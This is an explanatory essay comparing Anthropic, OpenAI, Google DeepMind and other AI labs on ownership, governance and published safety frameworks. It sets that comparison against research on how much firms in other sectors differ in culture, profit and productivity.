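# How similar the leading AI labs are to one another, measured against organisations in other sectors

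## Which companies are compared, and what it means for organisations to be alike

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field. They hire from the same pool of researchers, depend on the same few chip suppliers, publish similar safety documents and sell models that do much the same work, yet each presents itself as different from the others. How similar they are matters to customers and regulators. Switching labs does little to protect a customer from errors if both labs' models make the same mistakes, and a regulator who counts on one careful lab to set an example needs that lab to act differently from the others as well as present itself differently.

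The word "lab" dates from when these companies were mainly research groups. Some writers now prefer "AI company", because the companies sell software to hundreds of millions of people and employ lobbyists, which laboratories do not usually do. The objection is fair, and it affects the comparison, because comparing these companies with research institutes is very different from comparing them with software businesses.

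### Ten labs and who controls them

The table covers the three leading labs, two more American companies, four Chinese ones and one French one. Its last column concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it without the developer's permission.

| Lab | Founded | Owner | Legal form | Weights released? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
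| Anthropic | 2021 | Founders, staff, investors and, since November 2026, the public | Public benefit corporation, listed on Nasdaq | No |
| OpenAI | 2015 | OpenAI Foundation (in control), Microsoft, staff and other investors | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, unlisted | A few smaller models |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Alphabet | Part of a listed company | Smaller Gemma models only |
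| Meta | 2004, as Facebook | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Listed company | Llama models, 2023–2025 |
| xAI (SpaceXAI since July 2026) | 2023 | SpaceX | Part of a listed company | Some older Grok models |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the hedge fund High-Flyer | Chinese private company | Yes |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Public shareholders | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Most Qwen models, not the largest |
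| Moonshot | 2023 | Founders and investors, Alibaba among them | Chinese private company | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019, as Zhipu | Founders, investors and, since January 2026, the public | Listed in Hong Kong | Yes |
| Mistral | 2023 | Founders and investors, ASML among them | French private company | Many, not all |

*Ownership and release policy as of late 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and as of early 2026 for the others.*

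Anthropic's position changed most in 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised about $93.5 billion before costs, according to Anthropic (2026). The sale beat the record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that settle most questions of control and leave the buyers very little say. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven, according to Vonk (2026) in *Anthropic goes public*). The other belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Lichtenberg (2026) describes limits on the founders' share in *Anthropic’s dual-class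 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are split in the same way as the public's, and the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

Before it added the trust, Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company argued that this form lets directors consider the public but does not make them accountable to it, since only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The trust was meant to add that accountability. Anthropic called it an experiment, and the 2023 terms let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent.

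OpenAI has a similar design. The OpenAI Foundation, successor to the nonprofit of 2015, appoints every director of the business and can replace any of them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing when the company's value rises, but the Foundation does gain when OpenAI's value rises, because it owns part of the business. It held 26% when the current structure took effect in October 2025 (Microsoft held roughly 27%), and its interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). At the restructuring, the boards of the Foundation and the business had nearly the same members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI may soon have public shareholders too. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without setting a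 date (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

Formal power of this kind can be weak. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Hobart (2026) makes the general point in *Understanding Anthropic* that a company consists of people, and that owners struggle to make people do what they do not want to do.

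Control of xAI is simpler. The company merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI five months later (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Elon Musk holds 84% of the votes at SpaceX, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Although their legal forms differ, the American labs are alike in that ordinary shareholders cannot overrule the people in charge. This is true of Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta, and very nearly true of Alphabet, where two founders have about half the votes. It is also fairly normal in the technology industry. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have the more unusual arrangement, in which a separate body with a public mission picks the board.

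The labs' owners also overlap. Google, whose parent company owns Google DeepMind, holds non-voting stock in Anthropic and bought more alongside the November listing. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest outside shareholder at the 2025 restructuring, did too. The stock gives neither company a say in how Anthropic behaves, but both now profit if Anthropic, a rival of their own labs, does well.

### Alike compared with what?

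People who ask whether the labs are alike often confuse two questions: whether labs differ less from one another than firms in other sectors do, and whether labs as a group differ from other sectors. For example, AI companies differ from car makers in warning investors about catastrophe, but this doesn't show how similar Anthropic and OpenAI are to each other.

Suppose three labs score 70, 72 and 74 on a safety test, and three drug companies score 40, 60 and 80. The averages are 72 and 60, so the labs do better as a group. The within-sector spread, meaning how much organisations in the same line of business differ on a measure, is separate from the average. One way to express it is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, which is about 0.02 for the labs and 0.27 for the drug companies. If the labs instead scored 52, 72 and 92, their average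 would still be 72, but their coefficient of variation would be about 0.23, making them nearly as varied as the drug companies.

The comparison is also fair only if the other sector consists of direct competitors. Hobart notes that many of today's biggest companies each dominate their own category, because they have network effects and need relatively little capital. AI needs a lot of capital, so it can support several large companies in roughly the same business, as oil and car making did. The labs will look like near-copies of one another beside today's technology giants, which mostly do different things, but their similarity may look ordinary beside that of Ford and General Motors.

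### Four things that can be alike

Labs can resemble one another in their documents, their people and working culture, their products, and their conduct when a choice requires sacrifice. Labs can easily be alike in one of these respects and differ in another, and some of these respects are better evidence of similarity than others.

Documents are the easiest to copy. A company can quickly adopt a rival's policy, so matching documents are weak evidence that two companies work alike. Working culture, the values and habits that an organisation's members share and expect of one another, takes years to form, and outsiders learn about it mostly from surveys and former employees' accounts. Products are easier to measure, but companies competing for the same customers tend to build similar ones whatever they believe.

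How an organisation behaves when it has to give something up is the most informative of the four and the rarest, but using it requires deciding what counts as a real sacrifice. Some people in the industry argue that a lab's scarcest resource is time. They say managers will reluctantly give 5% of their computing power to safety research but will fight a delay to a release. If that is right, a postponed launch is stronger evidence of a lab's priorities than a large safety budget.

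Anthropic and OpenAI show that two labs can be alike in some ways and differ in others. Both are public benefit corporations that say their mission is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and their mission statements would be hard to tell apart without the names. They differ on advertising. According to Vonk, Anthropic's founders promised in their letter to investors that their chatbot, Claude, would carry no advertisements, because advertising revenue creates pressure to keep users engaged. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

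Anthropic's refusal of advertisements sets its conduct apart from OpenAI's, but the difference in values is probably smaller than it looks. According to Hobart, Anthropic's early customers were mostly software engineers and start-ups, whereas OpenAI has an enormous audience that pays nothing, so refusing advertisements costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. A fair comparison of conduct has to account for what each lab gave up.

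### Why organisations grow alike

The standard account of how organisations grow alike comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They observed that new fields usually contain many kinds of organisation, but that the members of a settled field look very similar. Market competition explains some of this, since inefficient forms die out. DiMaggio and Powell attributed the rest to three pressures within a field, namely rules, imitation and shared professional training, and called the process institutional isomorphism.

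Coercive pressure comes from governments and other bodies that an organisation depends on. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had authority over the change, and after nearly a year of talks with them OpenAI adopted a structure that kept the nonprofit in charge. This structure is closer to Anthropic's than the one OpenAI had proposed.

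Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty. When managers do not know what works, they copy a peer who seems to. Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy on testing for dangerous abilities, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. (Governments were asking for such policies by then, so imitation is unlikely to be the whole story.)

Normative pressure works through professions. People who have the same training, read the same papers and move between the same employers share one idea of good practice. Hobart recounts that four of Anthropic's seven founders had written *Scaling Laws*, an influential paper on how language models improve with size, before they left OpenAI. Anthropic bet on that finding from the start.

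DiMaggio and Powell also predicted that convergence would go furthest among organisations that depend on the same few suppliers, have ambiguous goals, cannot easily tell which methods produce which results, and hire on academic credentials. Frontier labs fit this description very closely. Nvidia, Broadcom and an arm of the chip maker TSMC were among the buyers of Anthropic's non-voting shares in November, and "benefit humanity" is a very ambiguous goal. The theory gives a reason to expect labs to become more alike over time, but it does not establish how alike they are now, or whether they are more alike than accounting firms.

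The most important point for safety in "The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) is that organisations can grow alike without working better. An organisation that resembles its peers finds it easier to recruit, win contracts and seem respectable, whether or not the practice it copied does any good. If ten labs adopt the same testing policy, that is evidence that the policy has become expected of them. Only a record of accidents or a good experiment could show whether it prevents accidents.

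### Three views of the labs

Critics of the industry often hold that the labs are variants of one organisation, though they usually grant that many employees are sincere. They claim that any safety policy bends once it seriously threatens a lab's place at the frontier, and that a lab that refused to bend would soon fall behind, leaving only those that gave way. They cite OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The company disbanded the team the next year, and former staff told reporters that the computing power had never arrived. Anthropic's history also fits, up to a point. Hobart first took it for a more cautious and less commercial OpenAI, and it has since carried out the largest share sale ever. A weakness of this view is that its holders can explain away almost any good deed as requiring little sacrifice or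 as useful publicity. The more careful critics therefore say in advance what would change their minds, such as a lab giving up a major government contract on principle and remaining at the frontier.

Others think that one lab, nearly always Anthropic, differs in ways that matter. They can point to its trustees, who have no money at stake, to the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares, and to the letter to investors, in which the founders reserve the option of moving more slowly for safety's sake even if they lose ground to competitors. The letter's example is a model that Anthropic at first held back from wide release because of its hacking ability. Most of this evidence, however, consists of documents and promises. Vonk observes that the law on public benefit corporations requires them to balance competing interests but guarantees no particular outcome, and nobody yet knows how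 Anthropic will balance them when growth disappoints its new shareholders. The lab that differs also need not be the most careful one, since a company in which one person holds 84% of the votes could depart from the pattern in any direction.

A third view holds that the differences among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are minor, and that the main divide is between these three and everyone else. The best evidence for this in the table is whether companies publish their models' weights. The three leading labs keep their strongest models' weights private, which lets them watch for misuse and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish theirs and give up both abilities. But the remaining companies are a mixed group that includes a retail conglomerate, a rocket company and a three-year-old French start-up, and Alibaba withholds its largest models as the leaders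 do. Legal form does not separate the three leaders from the rest either, since Google DeepMind and xAI both belong to conventional listed corporations.

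## How much organisations differ within other sectors

Each of these views assumes something about how much direct competitors normally differ. Economists and management researchers have measured this in other sectors for decades, mainly for working culture, profit and productivity, and the answer depends heavily on what they measure. Researchers using surveys often cannot distinguish the cultures of rival service firms, but one factory can easily produce twice as much from the same inputs as another making the same product.

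### Working culture in fifteen service firms

Jennifer Chatman and Karen Jehn's *Assessing the Relationship Between Industry Characteristics and Organizational Culture* (1994) is the study that comes closest to the question about labs. They compared 15 American firms in four service industries, including accounting and the postal service. Each of the 1,157 respondents sorted 54 short value statements, about things such as flexibility and risk taking, into piles from most to least characteristic of their own firm. Each pile could hold only a set number of statements, so nobody could rate their employer highly on everything. They then grouped the statements into seven dimensions of culture, including stability, innovation and outcome orientation (how much a firm stresses results).

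Firms in the same industry mostly had similar cultures. Of 238 comparisons within industries, 34 (14%) showed a statistically significant difference, meaning one too large to be easily explained by chance. Of 21 comparisons across industries, 9 (43%) did. Chatman and Jehn concluded that culture varies more between industries than within them, and that managers have less room to use culture as a competitive advantage than many writers had supposed.

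The two percentages are not quite comparable, because statistical significance depends on the number of respondents as well as the size of the difference. Each industry's data combines the answers from all its firms, so a modest gap between two industries can be significant when the same gap between two firms, each with a few dozen respondents, would not be.

Chatman and Jehn's other evidence was a set of F values, which measure how far apart the averages of several groups lie relative to how much people in the same group disagree. On stability, F was 160.36 when they grouped respondents by industry and 39.28 when they grouped them by firm. Every firm belongs to one industry, so the differences among the 15 firms include all the differences among the four industries. The industry value is larger because the calculation averages the differences over 3 degrees of freedom (four industries minus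 one) instead of 14 (fifteen firms minus one). It does not mean that industry matters about four times as much as the firm.

Multiplying each F by its degrees of freedom undoes the averaging and gives the approximate share of between-firm differences that industry accounts for:

share ≈ (3 × industry F) / (14 × firm F)

| Dimension | Industry F | Firm F | Approximate share due to industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
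| Stability | 160.36 | 39.28 | 87% |
| Innovation | 20.69 | 8.16 | 54% |
| Outcome orientation | 0.83 | 2.10 | 8% |

These shares are a rough recalculation, and Chatman and Jehn did not report them. The formula assumes that respondents disagree equally in both groupings, which is slightly wrong but probably moves the results by only a few points. A bigger issue is that even random groups would account for some of the differences. With 15 firms of equal size sorted into four groups, that share would average about 3/14, or 21%. The 8% for outcome orientation is below that, so knowing a firm's industry was no help on this dimension.

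The postal service also supplied 720 of the 1,157 respondents, and it was probably the only organisation in its industry. The 238 comparisons on seven dimensions imply 34 pairs of firms in the same industry, and 15 firms in four industries form 34 such pairs only if the industries contain eight, three, three and one. Everything distinctive about an organisation that is alone in its industry counts as an industry difference. If the postal service was that organisation and the other 14 firms had similar numbers of respondents, industry would seem to account for about half of the between-firm differences even if it had no influence. The 54% for innovation would then be unremarkable. The 87% for stability would still be high, but it may mean little more than that a public postal service values stability more than private service firms do.

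So the claim that industry largely determines culture is weaker than it looks from the F values. The finding that rivals usually have similar cultures holds up better, and it allows a rough estimate for the labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind form three pairs, which gives 21 comparisons across seven dimensions. If the labs resembled rival firms in this sample, and a survey had similar numbers of respondents, about three of the 21 comparisons would show a statistically significant difference. No published survey appears to have put these statements to staff at several labs, so the actual number is unknown.

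### Surveys with more firms and more industries

Larger surveys have found little sign that industries shape organisations' cultures, although there are good reasons to expect them to. Gordon (1991), in *Industry Determinants of Organizational Culture*, pointed out that companies in one industry face the same kind of competition, similar customer requirements and similar expectations from society, and argued that they must share certain cultural elements to survive.

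Anjali Chaudhry and three colleagues surveyed 3,245 people in 424 organisations and 12 industries for *What Matters More?* (2016). They measured three types of cultural norm: constructive, passive/defensive and aggressive/defensive. All three types differed significantly between organisations, but none differed significantly between industries, according to the journal abstract, which appears in Human Synergistics' *Does Industry Affect Organizational Culture?* (2020).

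Human Synergistics owns the questionnaires that the study used, and one of the four researchers, Robert Cooke, developed them. The company's brief adds a table in which industry characteristics account for 1–2% of the variation in culture and organisational characteristics for 12–15%. The abstract is the better guide, because the table answers a narrower question. "Industry characteristics" there means two numbers, an industry's growth rate and its spending on research and development. Two industries could match on both and still have very different cultures. "Organisational characteristics" means leadership behaviour, rewards and the fairness of appraisals, as described by the same employees who described the culture. A contented employee is likely to be kind about all of these at once, which would inflate the 12–15%. (The brief also advises organisations to compare themselves with organisations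 in general as well as with their own industry, which is convenient advice from a company that sells one questionnaire to every industry.)

Chaudhry and Chatman could both be right about what they measured. Chatman and Jehn asked people to rank values, which brings out what is distinctive about a workplace. Chaudhry's team asked about norms of behaviour that could apply in any organisation, and such general questions may miss what sets one industry apart. Their sample was far larger and didn't rely on a single employer, but it covered only 12 industries, and a test on so few can miss a moderate difference. The larger study is therefore better evidence that industry is not the main influence on culture in general than that industry has no influence. It provides little evidence about values that matter only in particular kinds of work, such as attitudes to catastrophic risk.

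A third survey, *Societal Culture and Industrial Sector Influences on Organizational Culture* (Brodbeck, Hanges and colleagues, 2003), also measured the influence of society, which both of these left out. It used answers from 3,859 middle managers at 208 finance, food processing and telecommunications organisations in 27 societies. On average, society accounted for 49% of the differences between organisations and industry for 4%. A further 29% came from combinations of the two, where an industry's culture departed from the national pattern in ways that varied between countries.

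Industry had a significant effect of its own on only one of the nine dimensions that Brodbeck and colleagues measured, gender equality, where telecommunications companies scored lower than banks and food companies. They suggested that the results were weak partly because they had designed their scales to compare societies, and so had not asked about practices that might distinguish a bank from a food company. Some of the 29% is probably chance, since there were only three or four organisations for each pairing of country and industry. Still, in a study of one country, such as Chatman and Jehn's, most of that 29% would count as industry differences, which may be part of why they found more.

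Financial firms' practices depended less on national values than those of food and telecommunications companies, and Brodbeck and colleagues suspected that this was because of global rules for moving money and information. AI labs also work in a global market, but they have no comparable body of shared rules. Anyone comparing a mix of American and Chinese labs could easily mistake national differences for differences between labs.

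Employees' online reviews allow much larger samples. *Corporate Culture and Industry-Fit* (Pasch, 2018) analysed more than 800,000 reviews of 540 listed American firms in 38 industries, taken from the website Glassdoor, and found that firms far from their industry's average culture were less productive. If being unusual lowers productivity, competition would push rivals towards one culture, much as Gordon argued. Low productivity could instead be the cause, since a firm in trouble probably gets unusual reviews. People in different industries also use different jargon, so software that measures culture from text can count differences in vocabulary as differences in culture, making industries look further apart than they are. *Fixed Effects Topic Model* (Biderman, Blei and colleagues, 2025) aims to correct this. Labs largely share a vocabulary, so the problem would distort a comparison of labs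 with banks much more than a comparison of labs with one another.

Differences between firms seem to last. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues used one of the largest datasets on corporate culture and found that firms with strong or weak cultures tend to keep them over the following decade. Firm fixed effects, meaning everything about a firm that stays constant over time, accounted for most of the variation. Li and colleagues trace this to the period around a firm's founding and to the founders' backgrounds. However, most firms stay in one industry, so a fixed effect also includes whatever the industry contributes. It is unclear what this implies for AI labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had different founders in different years, which makes lasting differences more likely, but Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and probably took some of its habits with them.

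### Profit

Profit is easier to measure than culture, and the research on it goes back further. The standard approach treats the profit rate of one business in one year as a sum:

profit rate = overall average + year effect + industry effect + corporate-parent effect + business effect + remainder

Each effect is a departure from average profit. For example, the industry effect is the departure shared by all soft-drink businesses, and the business effect is the departure specific to one of them after allowing for its industry and owner. Researchers then calculate how much of the total variation in profit each effect accounts for.

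The early results conflicted. The economist Richard Schmalensee reported in 1985 that industry mattered most. Rumelt (1991), in *How much does industry matter?*, separated lasting effects from temporary ones and found almost the reverse. Stable industry effects were small, effects of the individual business were very large, and the parent company had almost no effect. McGahan and Porter (1997), in *How Much Does Industry Matter, Really?*, found a larger industry effect than Rumelt had. They attributed 19% of the variation to industry, 32% to the specific business, 4% to the parent company and 2% to the year. Industry's share was smaller in manufacturing and larger in services, retail and transport, so the choice of comparison sector can change the answer.

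Some of the conflict comes from the arithmetic. *How Much Do Industry, Corporation, and Business Matter, Really?* (Vanneste, 2017) showed this with simulated data in which industry and business mattered exactly equally. It measured their importance by sums of squares, a common method that adds up squared differences without allowing properly for the number of groups. With two businesses in each industry, industry appeared to explain 51% of performance and business 19%. When only the structure of the sample changed, to 167 businesses in each industry, industry fell to 33% and business rose to 38%. The shares recalculated above from Chatman and Jehn's F values also use sums of squares, which is why random grouping alone gives industry a sizeable share of the differences between so few firms.

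Measuring by variance removes most of the problem because it accounts for the number of groups. Vanneste averaged variance-based results from 18 samples, with 225,183 yearly observations in total. Vanneste also lists sum-of-squares figures for the two earlier studies, which differ considerably from the percentages McGahan and Porter published.

| Source and method | Industry | Corporate parent | Specific business |
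| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McGahan and Porter, as published | 19% | 4% | 32% |
| McGahan and Porter, sum of squares | 7% | 12% | 35% |
| Rumelt, sum of squares | 10% | 12% | 41% |
| Vanneste, average of 18 samples, variance | 8% | 14% | 36% |

Industry's share of the variance in profitability ranges from 7% to 19%, so no single figure is reliable. The share for the specific business is more stable, at 32–41%, and is the largest in every row. Competitors in the same industry normally differ in profitability, and the differences persist. Vanneste found that business effects are more than four times as large as industry effects when measured by variance, but only about twice as large when measured by standard deviation, which does not square the differences.

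These studies also show why ownership complicates comparisons between labs. Google DeepMind is one business inside Alphabet, so a researcher could in principle use Alphabet's other businesses to separate the lab's effect from its parent's. Anthropic has no parent with other businesses, so the two effects can't be distinguished. Alphabet might account for much of any difference between the two labs.

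Vanneste adds that a statistical effect is not a cause, and that a small effect can still matter, since a slight difference in performance can decide whether a business survives. The same applies to safety, because two labs could score within a point of each other on most measures but differ on the one procedure that stops a dangerous release.

### Productivity

Factories differ even more plainly. Economists compare them by total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given combination of labour, equipment and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile makes on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs (a difference of 0.651 in natural logarithms). In an industry whose gap is one standard deviation above the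 average, the ratio is about 2.3. The average ratio in China and India exceeds 5.

Competition does not close gaps like these quickly. More productive plants are more likely to survive, but Syverson reports that between 60% and 80% of a plant's lead or lag typically carries over to the next year. Economists measure productivity as the output left over after accounting for the inputs they can observe, so part of the 1.92 ratio could reflect better-trained workers or higher prices. But prices probably hide some of the spread, because most of the data record revenue instead of physical output, and efficient producers tend to charge less.

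The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* also measures productivity gaps between plants, covering 86 American manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. It compares plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles, a narrower band than Syverson's. In the average industry in 2021, the plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as the plant at the 25th, but only about 1.7 times as much per unit of all inputs combined. The gap in output per hour is larger partly because some plants have more machinery than others.

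The ratios also differ widely between industries, which the averages don't show. For all inputs combined, the ratio among beverage makers was 3.3 in 2000 and 1.8 in 2021. Among makers of vehicle bodies and trailers, it was 1.3 in 2021. Anyone claiming that labs are "more alike than manufacturers" would have to specify which manufacturers and which year.

The plants have not grown more alike either. Between 1987 and 2021 the average ratio rose from about 2.3 to 2.6 for output per hour and from 1.6 to 1.7 for output relative to all inputs. This is consistent with DiMaggio and Powell, whose theory concerns how organisations are set up rather than how well they perform, and who warn that the two are not always linked.

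Management practices are closer to what a safety framework tries to regulate. For *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked with the Census Bureau to survey 35,000 American plants in 2010 and 2015. Plants varied enormously in how far they used structured management, and these practices accounted for more than 20% of the variation in productivity, at least as much as research spending, information technology or workers' skills. 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. Head offices evidently struggle to get their own sites to work the same way, and a lab with separate research, product and safety teams may have the same difficulty.

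### What a fair comparison of labs has to hold fixed

The spread among labs can be meaningfully compared with the spread in another sector only if both use the same measure. Manufacturing plants differ by a factor of 2.6 or 1.7 depending on the denominator, and the choice of questionnaire may explain much of the disagreement between Chatman and Chaudhry. The coefficient of variation has no units, but it works only for quantities with a true zero. Subtracting 50 points from hypothetical scores of 70, 72 and 74 for the three labs would raise their coefficient from about 0.02 to 0.07 without any change in the labs. A safety index for AI companies and an index for drug companies almost certainly have different zero points.

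How broadly a sector is defined matters nearly as much. "Finance" in Brodbeck's survey covers almost any financial company, and the official beverage industry runs from bottled water to spirits. "Frontier AI lab" is narrower than either. Narrow groups usually vary less, so the three leading labs would probably look alike beside financial companies in general even if they differed as much as any three investment banks. Large accounting firms with the same kind of client, or makers of large passenger aircraft, would be a fairer comparison. A lab is a whole firm, so it should also be compared with whole firms rather than single shops or plants. For retail, the Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* provide separate data for shops and firms.

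The way organisations are selected for the comparison can change the result even more. A lab counts as "frontier" because its models are among the best, so the definition removes most of the variation in ability. Suppose that an industry has 100 plants, that the logarithm of their productivity follows a bell curve, and that the 90th-percentile plant is 1.92 times as productive as the 10th-percentile plant, as in Syverson's figures. The best plant would then typically be only about 15% more productive than the third best. Someone who looked only at the top three would conclude that the industry was nearly uniform. The gaps between three leading labs should therefore be compared with the gaps between the three leading firms in another sector, not with the gap between that sector's 90th and 10th percentiles.

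This kind of selection affects some measures far more than others. Picking companies for the ability of their models reduces the variation in ability and in anything closely tied to it, such as computing power. It may not reduce the variation in culture or in willingness to turn down a contract. If leading labs turn out to be far apart in conduct, that would be a real finding, even if their closeness in ability may only reflect how the group was defined. Surveys can add another selection effect, since companies that agree to answer may be more open than those that refuse. American nuclear operators are an easier case, because a government licence determines which companies belong to the group. Country also needs attention, because society mattered much more than industry in Brodbeck's results. The cleanest comparison for the three leading labs would use other firms with headquarters in the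 same countries, mainly the United States, with Britain for Google DeepMind.

People in the same organisation often describe its culture differently, which limits these comparisons. Chatman and Jehn's F values imply that a respondent's firm accounted for about a third of the differences among respondents on stability and for less than 3% on outcome orientation. The rest was disagreement among colleagues at the same firm. Quotations from one employee, or even five, are therefore weak evidence about a lab's culture.

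Three labs are also very few for estimating a spread. If we treat them as a sample of what companies in their position tend to be like, and their scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. With nine companies, the interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.9 times the observed value, and with twenty it is 0.8 to 1.5. Sampling error doesn't matter if the aim is only to describe these three labs as they are today, but errors in the scores still do, and they can easily be larger than a gap of two or three points.

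## Safety frameworks at twelve AI companies

The labs' safety frameworks, which are their policies on testing for dangerous abilities and responding to them, are a good starting point for comparing them because the companies publish them and anyone can score them against the same list. No company had a framework before September 2023. About two years later twelve did, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

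The twelve companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral were not on METR's list, so the scores cover only companies that were willing to write a framework.

### How one company's policy became a legal requirement

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also promised to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls for "exportable" risk governance and hopes that other companies will draw on its example.

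OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025). Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, according to the list of versions in its *Frontier safety*. No law required any of this, so the likely pressures were imitation and shared professional ideas. These are hard to tell apart, because researchers read rivals' policies and also bring ideas with them when they change jobs. But OpenAI acknowledged some influences in footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it says that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which risks to track.

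A few days after Google DeepMind's release, governments added pressure at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was a mild form of coercive pressure, since a company that broke its promise risked embarrassment but no fine. The remaining nine companies on METR's list all published their frameworks after Seoul. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) also signed, but neither was on METR's list more than six months after the deadline. Other companies seem to have taken the date seriously. Google DeepMind (2025) released its second version on 4 February, praising the Seoul commitments as a step towards a collective effort, and OpenAI issued its progress report three days later.

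Legal requirements came next, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two of them. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish a framework, and companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act must supply one to the EU AI Office. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. According to GovAI, the labs' frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act. Lawmakers therefore took a kind of policy that one company had devised for itself and required a version of it from that company's competitors.

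Legal pressure has also affected which risks the companies write about. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A year later it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, the four risks that the EU Code tells every signatory to assess. OpenAI still uses the older framework for its own approach, and explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also deals with legal duties in separate documents.

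If this continues, the labs' legal documents will probably grow more alike while their voluntary ones stay different. California's fine could also make the voluntary documents vaguer, since a company that promises less is less likely to be fined for breaking its promises.

### The three leading labs side by side

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

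| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
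| Thresholds | Four, described in words | "High" and "Critical" for each risk | "Critical capability levels", with "tracked capability levels" in some areas |
| When a model crosses one | Anthropic applies its planned safeguards and explains in a public Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks | High: safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Wide release requires an approved safety case; a pause is possible but not automatic |
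| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust too | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | Internal councils |
| Outside review | Compulsory in some cases | When OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible | "Where required or appropriate" |

*Google DeepMind's entries on consequences and decision-makers follow its 2025 versions.*

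All three companies name a few extreme dangers, test models for them and base their safeguards on the results. METR lists nine elements that frameworks tend to share, but says each policy takes a distinct approach.

The companies' lists of risks overlap but are not identical. Anthropic's framework sets no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company's best-known act of restraint was to hold back a model from wide release in 2026 because it considered the model too good at hacking. Someone who had read only the frameworks would not have predicted that decision.

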